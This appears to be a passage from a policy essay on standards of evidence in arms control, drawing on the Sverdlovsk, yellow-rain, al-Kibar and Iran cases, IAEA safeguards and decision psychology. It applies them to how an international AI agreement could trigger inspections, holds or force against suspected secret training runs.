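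American intelligence got its best early evidence of a Soviet biological weapons violation from an accident. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory that American analysts already suspected, and killed at least 68 people. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how the evidence accumulated. In October 1979 the CIA had little beyond émigré rumours, which it thought insufficient to show a violation. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepts from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks.

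By March 1980 an intelligence committee judged that there was a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department's declassified *Intelligence Assessment* records both this judgment and the department's dissent. Its analysts agreed that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks, but not that the site was currently producing weapons. The department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and denied any breach.

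The anthrax outbreak had three possible explanations: contaminated meat, a leak from the defensive research that the treaty allowed, or a leak from a weapons plant. Proof that the victims had inhaled spores would rule out only the meat. To tell whether the leak came from defensive research or a weapons plant, analysts also needed to know how much anthrax had escaped. In 1986 the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated the amount at up to 10 kilograms, far more than defensive research would need.

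Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, doubted for years the American account that the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from a military site, and in 1988 he called the Soviet explanation of tainted meat plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and obtained autopsy evidence, wind records and the victims' addresses. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. But Meselson estimated that the site had released no more than a gram of anthrax, an amount that defensive research could explain. American weapons experts rejected that estimate.

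Another US accusation from the same period has held up much less well. In September 1981 the Reagan administration charged that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were using toxins, which became known as yellow rain. Its evidence included refugees' accounts and spotted leaves that contained fungal toxins. Academic scientists replied that the toxins occurred naturally in the region and that the spots were honeybee droppings. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) argued in *Yellow Rain* that the accusation had collapsed, but the United States had still not retracted it when Tucker (2001) reviewed the dispute.

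Officials made both the yellow rain and Sverdlovsk accusations confidently, so outsiders couldn't tell from their confidence which was sound. The weaker accusation, about yellow rain, probably also made the stronger one less credible. Wampler and Blanton think the failure of the yellow rain evidence added to Meselson's doubts about what the same agencies said about Sverdlovsk.

In *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could probably prepare for large-scale production within days to weeks, and that even on-site inspections might not detect this in time. Despite the short warning time, a severe response was unattractive because attacking a nuclear superpower might have started the war in which the weapons would be used. B was therefore negative for an attack, even though the accusation was true.

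That left only mild responses. In October 1980 US Secretary of State Muskie proposed talks between experts and mentioned possible multilateral action, but he also told the Soviet ambassador that Washington still wanted to ratify the SALT II nuclear arms treaty. The ambassador replied that the two sides had already discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times", according to *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*. The CIA's *CBW SIG Issues* reports that a year later a group of officials recommended publicising the issue at the United Nations and calling a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members.

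Much stronger evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main institutes, defected to Britain. Even then, the American and British governments protested privately (Hoffman 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Senior officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count. They obtained visits to some facilities in January 1991, which made them more suspicious, but Soviet denials continued. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

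The defector's evidence made it almost certain that a violation had occurred, but it did not make a severe response any more useful. Western leaders also had to settle Germany's future with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose power was fading, and a public confrontation could have put that settlement at risk.

The Soviet side had received false evidence too. Leitenberg writes that American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons programme after renouncing it in 1969. He doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book he co-wrote, says the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

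### Al-Kibar: shared intelligence, different decisions

In 2007 the United States and Israel shared intelligence about a building in the Syrian desert but reached different conclusions about using force. American officials described their evidence in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They had known since 2001 that North Korean nuclear organisations were working with Syria, and in 2005 they learned of a joint project in the country's east. Satellite images then showed a large building near the Euphrates, at al-Kibar. It had no massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system, so nothing visible from above identified it as a reactor.

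In spring 2007 the Americans acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some from inside. The windows, doors and ducts in the photographs matched the satellite images, and the arrangement of tubes in the top of the reactor resembled that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The photographs were nearly conclusive, whereas the satellite images alone could hardly distinguish a reactor from other large buildings.

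The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant to extract plutonium from its fuel and no work on a bomb. Yet they told reporters they believed the plutonium was for weapons, because they could see no other use for it. One official explained that "low confidence" referred to how little direct evidence they had, not to how likely they thought the conclusion was. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Cloak and stagger* called this linguistic fumbling. The distinction is sound, but a president deciding whether to bomb a building also needs to know how likely the conclusion is.

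The United States considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force to make Syria dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. President George W. Bush later wrote that he had told Israel's prime minister he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and destroyed the reactor on 6 September.

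The two governments' different stakes are enough to explain this disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that both put the chance that the reactor was for weapons at 80 per cent. Bombing is then better than diplomacy when the extra harm it would do if Syria was innocent is less than four times the extra loss it would avert if Syria was guilty. Israel could plausibly think the harm was below that threshold, since it was within easy reach of a Syrian weapon, while the United States, already fighting in Iraq over weapons that didn't exist, could plausibly think it was above.

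Israel also had reason to strike early, because the officials thought the reactor was weeks or possibly months from operating, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material. Israel struck before Syria had loaded any fuel. The Americans then kept what they knew from the public for seven months because, an official said, publicity would have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. The silence reduced the risk of a wider war, and would have done so even if Israel had been wrong about the building.

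Syria demolished and buried the ruins of the suspected reactor. The White House (2008) took this cover-up as further evidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Syria's president called the building a military site under construction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Syria might also have buried the ruins of a secret conventional weapons plant, so the cover-up was stronger evidence that it was hiding something than that it was seeking a bomb. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, but inspectors never established what the plutonium was for.

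An AI agreement can avoid some disputes over purpose by banning an act regardless of why it was done. Syria broke its obligations by failing to declare the reactor, whatever it meant to do with the plutonium. A secret training run above the limit would also be a violation, regardless of what the model was for. Purpose would still matter when a state considers a severe response, because it affects how much harm the response would prevent.

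### Iran: a short breakout time and disputed intent

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran was known to have enriched uranium, and the IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June, when the attacks began. By the agency's measure, that was enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Iran had also run a weapons programme until 2003. At the al-Kibar briefing in 2008, American officials stressed that Iran had stopped only its work on warhead design and was continuing with enrichment and missiles.

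The dispute was over whether Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not restarted the old programme. Israel said it had new intelligence of work on a weapon. President Donald Trump said in June that Gabbard was wrong. Days after the attacks began, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a nuclear weapon.

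Estimates of the time left also varied, partly because they measured different things. The Pentagon's intelligence agency thought Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for a first weapon in less than a week. American officials quoted in the press thought Iran was up to three years from being able to deliver one to a target. The shorter estimate matters more if air strikes can destroy enrichment plants but not a small hidden workshop for assembling the bomb.

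But Iran's breakout time had been short since at least early 2023, when a Pentagon official put it at about 12 days. If a rival could break out within days for more than two years and has not, the short time alone is weak evidence that it is about to. Israel had another reason to hurry, since its strikes in 2024 had weakened Iran's air defences and an attack might become harder later. That affects B and C, but it isn't evidence of Iran's intentions. American and Iranian negotiators were also due to meet on 15 June, two days after the bombing began, so diplomacy was still an option.

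The June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. As of mid-November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors also hadn't seen another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the attacks. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

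EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency also can't establish the current size, composition or location of the 60 per cent stockpile. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again demanded access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

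The 2025 strikes therefore can't yet count as either a false alarm or a justified action. They set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium at its known plants, but left inspectors knowing much less about the material that mattered most. Iran's refusal to admit them is only weak evidence that it is hiding a weapons programme, because a state that has been through two bombing campaigns might fear that inspectors' reports would help to plan a third. A government that bombed a suspected AI site would likewise risk losing sight of all the other sites, so its estimate of C should include the violations it would then miss.

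### Whether people adjust their criterion enough

Historians can't easily tell whether officials demanded too little evidence or misread what they had. In experiments, psychologists can separate these two errors because they know the true answer and control the prior probability and the payoffs.

People often neglect the prior probability when they interpret a test result. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. A person who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95 per cent. An official who made the same mistake about the 200 monitored AI sites, where about 2 per cent of alarms are correct, would take almost every alarm as proof of cheating.

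In other tasks people give the evidence too little weight. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described an experiment with two bags of poker chips, one 70 per cent red and the other 70 per cent blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97 per cent, but people typically say 70 to 80 per cent. Their answers imply a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4, when the actual ratio is about 30.

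Experiments on the criterion itself usually find that people move it too little, as Landy's review noted. In 2015 Ackermann and Landy asked people which of two places a target had appeared in, varying how often it appeared in each place and how much a correct answer paid. People favoured the likelier or better-paid place, but not enough to earn the most money. Their attitudes to money and probability did not fully explain the shortfall. In 2001 Bohil and Maddox found that people came closer to the best criterion when one answer was correct three times as often than when it paid three times as much, although the best criterion is the same in both cases. Officials who behave like this will adjust too little for the harm of a wrongful strike.

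The effect could be serious for the undeclared building. Suppose ministers move only halfway, on a logarithmic scale, from a neutral likelihood ratio of 1 to the correct one. To suspend the agreement, they would require a ratio of 1.8 instead of 3.2, which would not change their decision. But to launch a strike they would require only 6.5 instead of 42, and the satellite evidence, with a ratio of nine, would persuade them to attack. If they compared the strike with suspension instead of with doing nothing, they would require 11 instead of 120 and would only just hold back. (The halfway assumption is illustrative. Nobody has measured it for ministers, who have more time and more advice than people in a laboratory.)

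People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is a further problem for analysts who watch for violations. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered pictures, rather like X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. If an alarm leads only to a second look, treaty monitors should usually accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer violations.

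In 2007 the same group tried to fix this by interrupting the search with short practice periods in which targets were common and searchers learned at once whether they were right. When targets became rare again, the searchers kept a better threshold for deciding whether a target was present. An inspectorate could give its analysts similar practice by planting known test cases among their routine images and power records.

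## Who sets the threshold and how an agreement can write it down

Under an AI agreement, three groups would each set a threshold. Engineers would decide which readings make an instrument raise an alarm. A council or inspectorate would decide when the evidence amounts to a finding of non-compliance. Each government would then decide when to respond.

They have different harms in mind. An engineer's false alarm costs analysts a few days, while a violation that sets off no alarm may never get a second look, so engineers can afford a sensitive setting. Council members who wrongly find a state in breach damage that state's reputation and their own. Ministers have to think about a permanent lead for the rival, or a war. In the running example, a private query was worthwhile once the probability of a violation passed 1 per cent, but a strike only above 86 per cent. (As before, all numbers about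 the building and the monitored sites are illustrative.)

An agreement can cause problems by tying suspension too closely to a formal finding of non-compliance. Suppose states could suspend their obligations only after such a finding, and the council made one only if it was 95 per cent sure. After the satellite images, the probability that the undeclared building hid a violation was 32 per cent, which was high enough to justify suspension but too low for a finding. The monitoring state would have to either keep to the limit despite the risk or break the agreement itself. It would be better to let states take temporary steps while a question is still open, and to reserve the formal finding for permanent penalties.

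A finding shouldn't commit a government to a severe response either. By 1990 Western governments were almost certain that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but an attack would still have made matters worse.

### How nuclear inspectors chose their numbers

The IAEA (2022) uses numerical probabilities for alarms but leaves it to judgment whether a violation occurred. Before its inspectors test whether a plant's nuclear material balances, they choose a false alarm probability, generally a small one such as 1 per cent, to limit the number of innocent discrepancies they must investigate. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* lists three common levels for the probability of detection: 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) and 90 per cent (high).

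These levels determine how much the inspectors have to check. If a plant has N similar items and a cheat would have to falsify at least D of them, the number to check at random is about

n = N(1 − beta^(1/D)),

where beta is the miss probability the inspectors will accept. Suppose AI inspectors used this formula at a data centre with 1,000 declared servers, and a cheat would have to remove at least 50 of them to gain anything. The inspectors would need to check 5 servers to reach the low level, 14 for the medium level and 46 for the high level. If removing only 10 servers were worthwhile, the high level would take 206 checks. The real chance of detection may be lower, because the formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a falsified item when they see one.

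The agency also has to decide how quickly it should detect a diversion. It starts from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn its material into the metal parts of a bomb. Estimates of this time assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process and has built the non-nuclear parts. The table lists these estimates beside the agency's timeliness goals (its target times for detection), as Cochran (2005) reported them in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

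| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

An advisory group of technical experts proposed the original detection goals in 1977. According to Cochran, the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Cochran also says that the agency's limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

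Cochran also objects to the goals themselves. For metal, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish the weapon parts before inspectors were due to notice. Even detection within ten days would leave too little time for the agency's staff to report to its board, for the board to report to the UN Security Council, and for diplomacy.

An AI agreement could avoid this mistake by working backwards from the breakout time. If breakout takes twelve months, a council needs three to reach a finding, and a response needs two to work, then the alarm has to come within seven months of the start of cheating. A faster council would leave more time for detection, so the agreement could rely on less sensitive instruments with fewer false alarms.

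### Three inspections or seven

Governments have no formula for deciding whether a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. The United States and the Soviet Union faced that question in the test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. More inspections would give more assurance but also more chances to spy. Daley stresses that neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

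The chance that three or seven inspections would reach the site of a secret test depended on how many earthquakes looked like bombs. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous events a year and five of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. If better seismographs cut the ambiguous events to 20, including the same five tests, three inspections would have a 60 per cent chance, which is higher than the chance with seven inspections and the older seismographs.

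That estimate was also open to dispute. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This worked, but how far a cheat could rely on it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and whether the cavity would hold. Opponents and supporters of a ban each chose the assumptions that suited them. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to make the general point that instruments limit the range of reasonable answers and politicians choose within that range.

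The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections. Because they refused to accept some doubt, they ended up with no limit on underground testing.

Daley expects the same contest over a limit on AI training. Governments would have to agree how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how soon. Opponents could present impossible demands as engineering requirements. A written detection level would make this harder, because anyone who called the monitoring inadequate would have to say which level they wanted and what they would give up to get it.

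### From an alarm to a finding

If a nuclear plant's records disagree with each other or with what inspectors see, the IAEA calls this a discrepancy and looks for an innocent cause. A more serious problem may count as an anomaly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion of nuclear material or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion. Examples include a large gap in the material balance, tampering with the agency's equipment and a refusal to admit inspectors. Failing to meet an inspection objective can also count, whatever the reason. Inspectors can therefore record an anomaly without estimating how likely the state is to want a bomb.

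The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its safeguards obligations but sets no level of proof. The agency's statute allows its Board of Governors to act on possible non-compliance. The governors represent member states, so they may hesitate to accuse an ally or be too ready to accuse an enemy.

Two rules make the inspectors' task easier. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, diversion includes removing material from peaceful use "for purposes unknown". The agency has to show that the material is gone, and the state can't protect itself by refusing to say where it went. The agency may also seek a special inspection if the state's information and explanations aren't adequate for it to do its job. Inspectors can apply that test long before they know whether a violation has taken place, because it concerns the quality of the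 explanation.

The agency also avoids writing down a prior probability of cheating. Under its older inspection rules, it assumed that any state might have hidden plants, regardless of what else it knew about that state. Since the early 2000s it has increasingly adapted inspections to each state, using six factors that include the state's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. But when analysts map how a state could get weapons material, they leave out its intentions. This is a sensible compromise between rivals because they might agree on what each of them could build, even if they never agree on how trustworthy each of them is.

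### Who can block an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The accuser therefore doesn't have to persuade a majority that the suspicion is sound.

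Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty but reversed the default, so that an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. If either suspected the other, the suspect could veto the inspection. In the running example, the monitoring state would need its rival's permission to look inside the undeclared building.

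The chemical weapons rule wouldn't quite work in an agreement between two powers. It excludes the accuser and the accused from voting, so nobody would be left to vote and every request would go ahead. The annual cap on inspections would be the only protection against harassment. The two powers could instead let a few neutral states sit on the council and block abusive requests. They might find it hard to agree on any neutral states, but they would only have to do so once.

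A state may have a strong right to inspect and still not use it. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They observe that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful patron. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power, so a smaller member with good evidence might keep quiet.

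### What AI proposals require as evidence

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines twenty terms, down to the speed of the cables that link a group of chips. It doesn't define "credible information", which a challenge inspection requires, or "credible evidence", which a state needs before it uses sabotage or force. It also doesn't set a standard of proof for the council's decision that a state has violated the agreement.

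The deadlines are more precise. A suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, half what the chemical weapons treaty allows. It must open a site within 24 hours of the council ordering an inspection. But the council has no deadline for deciding whether to order one, so a member could stall an inspection by delaying that decision.

Even the five-day limit may be too slow to catch a run in progress. A site with 10,000 H100s would pass the draft's computing limit in about three days at typical utilisation. If a violator would still need months after that to gain an irreversible lead, the deadlines are short enough to prevent a breakout, though not the violation itself. If the forbidden model could itself speed up AI research, its finished weights might already be on their way to another site when the explanation arrived.

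The draft's main weakness is that a state needs less agreement to attack a site than to inspect it. An inspection requires consensus, but a single state may take "Protective Actions", including military ones, if it considers its evidence credible and the action necessary and proportionate. The draft treats such actions as a last resort, but the council reviews them only afterwards. A government whose request for an inspection was vetoed could then claim that force was the only option left. The draft's short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling, though it acknowledges that no text can stop a state from defending itself.

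The draft also asks members not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions. If a bombed state respected that clause, a wrongful strike would do less harm. With B at 9, cutting that harm, C, from 20 to 10 would lower the threshold for choosing a strike over doing nothing from 69 to 53 per cent. But an innocent nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed would probably retaliate anyway, so a government that relied on the clause would attack on too little evidence.

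Another provision treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. As with the nuclear rule about unknown purposes, the accuser does not have to prove intent. That is reasonable for deciding whether to inspect or demand a halt, but dangerous for deciding whether to bomb. A company that carelessly went slightly over the limit would count as a threat to everyone on earth, and only the requirement of proportionality would protect it.

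*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) concentrates on how states could check each other's computing and largely leaves enforcement aside. It lists the certainty a verifier needs as one of the political choices states face. Daley wants the two powers to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences, which could include extra inspections and the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley leaves the level of proof to the negotiators.

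Proposals for AI incidents contain more definite triggers. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado set out eight criteria that an assessor applies in order. The accompanying paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that need only an alert and those that need no international response. Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a developer's loss of control over its system. Other incidents qualify for escalation if they reach at least level four of five in severity and spread across borders.

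These criteria exclude military uses and concern incidents, not cheating on a treaty. They also describe how serious an event is, not how sure the assessor is that it happened. But an AI agreement could borrow the early trigger. Finding a large undeclared cluster could lead immediately to an inspection, even without evidence that anyone had used it for a forbidden run.

### Numbers or words

Treaties often set numerical limits. A 1974 treaty, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps because they prevent arguments over vague language. But a cap on training runs doesn't specify how sure a government must be, before acting, that a run exceeded the cap.

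A numerical standard of proof would depend on someone's assumptions, including how likely cheating was before the evidence arrived. Suppose the agreement allowed suspension whenever the evidence was at least six times as likely under cheating as under compliance. That threshold is about right for a government that initially put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent, given the earlier costs and with inspection as the alternative. A government that started at 1 per cent should require evidence five times as strong. Nobody has yet measured the error rates needed to calculate such a ratio for AI monitoring, so officials would be arguing over guesses.

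Words are easier to agree on than numbers because each side can read them differently. In 1988, according to Harack and colleagues, US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a new missile treaty by telling Congress that it allowed "effective verification", though no verification was 100 per cent certain. But this flexibility is a problem in a crisis. If one minister takes "credible evidence" to mean a 20 per cent chance of a violation and another takes it to mean 80 per cent, the first will think the evidence about the undeclared building is enough to permit an attack and the second will not.

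Gomez and Machado found a similar difficulty in the European Union's AI Act, where one kind of serious incident depends on whether someone has infringed laws that protect fundamental rights. Officials can hardly decide that under time pressure. Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes beforehand and testing them on realistic cases. An AI treaty could list what counts as credible evidence of a violation, such as an undeclared cluster above a certain size or a workload check that fails twice on independently written software. Both sides could test the list on invented cases before signing, and would soon discover where they disagreed.

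Cheats can design around a list of evidence, and the list will become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. The list therefore belongs in an annex that a technical body can revise. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body tighten computing limits immediately if delay was dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The same procedure could update the list of evidence, as long as no change applied to conduct before it took effect.

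### Automatic triggers or discretion

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger challenge inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. An automatic inspection is also less insulting, because it doesn't imply that another government suspects a violation. Automatic triggers also prevent a minister from quietly dropping the matter to protect a trade deal. The researchers leave how to calibrate these triggers to later work.

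That calibration would determine whether the system was tolerable. The checks on 200 sites produced about 24 false alarms a year. If an inspection instead required two independent checks to flag the same site in the same month, false alarms would cause about one inspection every four years. The chance of catching a violation in any one month would fall from 80 to 64 per cent, but repeating the checks monthly could largely make up for this if the violation lasted and the results were independent. However, if both checks shared a software fault, an automatic rule would send inspectors to dozens of innocent sites, whereas an experienced official would call the manufacturer.

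Discretion lets officials consider what the instruments can't measure, such as a warning from the other government that it is testing a new power plant. It also lets them act on a whistleblower's report that fits no trigger. But they can also use it to excuse friends and harass enemies. How much discretion to allow depends on the response being triggered. An unnecessary query does little harm, so an automatic rule for sending queries is acceptable even if it is often wrong. Making a missile strike automatic would be absurd, because a faulty sensor could start a war.

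Harack and colleagues describe an automatic hold that falls between these extremes. When a declared data centre finishes training a model, the hardware encrypts it with two keys, one from each side. The developer can't use the model until the verifier has completed its checks and released its key. If the checks find inconsistencies, the verifier can keep its key until the developer resolves them. Suppose a month's hold prevents 3 units of harm if there is a violation and causes 0.05 units if there isn't. The hold would then be worthwhile whenever the probability of a violation is above 2 per cent. A hostile verifier could invent inconsistencies to slow its rival down, so the agreement would need a time limit or an appeal. The method also does nothing about the undeclared building, where the verifier has no equipment.

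### Making the suspected state explain

An agreement could require a suspected state to give a satisfactory explanation by a set deadline after an alarm, and treat failure to do so as a breach in its own right. The state usually knows what a suspicious building is for and can prove it far more easily than a foreign intelligence service can. The rule also takes away a violator's easiest tactic, which is to stay silent until it is too late for other states to respond.

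Even honest states will sometimes fail to explain an alarm in time. Suppose a complying state faces 24 false alarms a year and can explain 98 per cent of them by the deadline. It has a 38 per cent chance of missing at least one deadline each year. If every missed deadline led to suspension, the agreement would probably collapse within a few years even if nobody cheated. To bring the chance below 3 per cent, the state would have to explain 99.9 per cent of alarms in time. A failure to explain should therefore lead first to an inspection, and to penalties only if the state blocks the inspection.

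The duty to explain also has to be narrow. A government can show what is inside a particular building, but it can't show that it has no secret data centre anywhere. Harack and colleagues describe this difficulty for computer systems, where a state can open one system to the verifier and still keep a hidden one beside it. Iraq was in a similar position before the 2003 invasion. An agreement should let the accuser ask only about specific sites, chips or records, and should define in advance what counts as an adequate answer.

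Some honest answers would reveal military secrets. Nuclear inspectors handle this through managed access, which lets a state shield sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still do their work. If a state can't provide access it owes under the stronger inspection protocol, the IAEA expects it to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. An AI agreement could likewise shift the burden of proof to the state but let a military site meet it through power records or a check on a sealed computer, so the state could clear itself without revealing its secrets.

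### A joint technical panel

The two powers could ask a joint panel of experts to assess the evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. A panel could also review evidence that neither government would publish. Daley suggests that such a panel keep its methods secret and release its conclusions, but warns that this will fail if either side distrusts how the panel handles information or describes its results.

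There is little precedent for a neutral inspectorate between two rivals. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, states inspected each other directly in 95 per cent of cases under bilateral treaties. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each side trusted its own inspectors, so a panel would have to work alongside national inspectors and intelligence agencies rather than replace them.

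A panel with equal numbers from each side may also split by nationality on important questions. Ministers would learn very little from such a split, but a lot from a finding that experts from both sides supported. Suppose the suspected state's own experts would confirm a real violation one time in five, and would wrongly confirm a false one only once in 200 cases. Their confirmation would raise the probability of a violation at the undeclared building from 32 to 95 per cent, while their refusal would lower it only to 28 per cent. The panel should therefore publish how its members voted and why, and no agreement should require the panel to be unanimous before a state may respond.

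If the panel reported only the likelihood ratio and left the prior to each government, the suspected state's experts could take part without first conceding that their government might be cheating. The agreement should also make the panel report by a fixed date even if its members disagree, because a violator gains from every week they spend trying to agree on a text.
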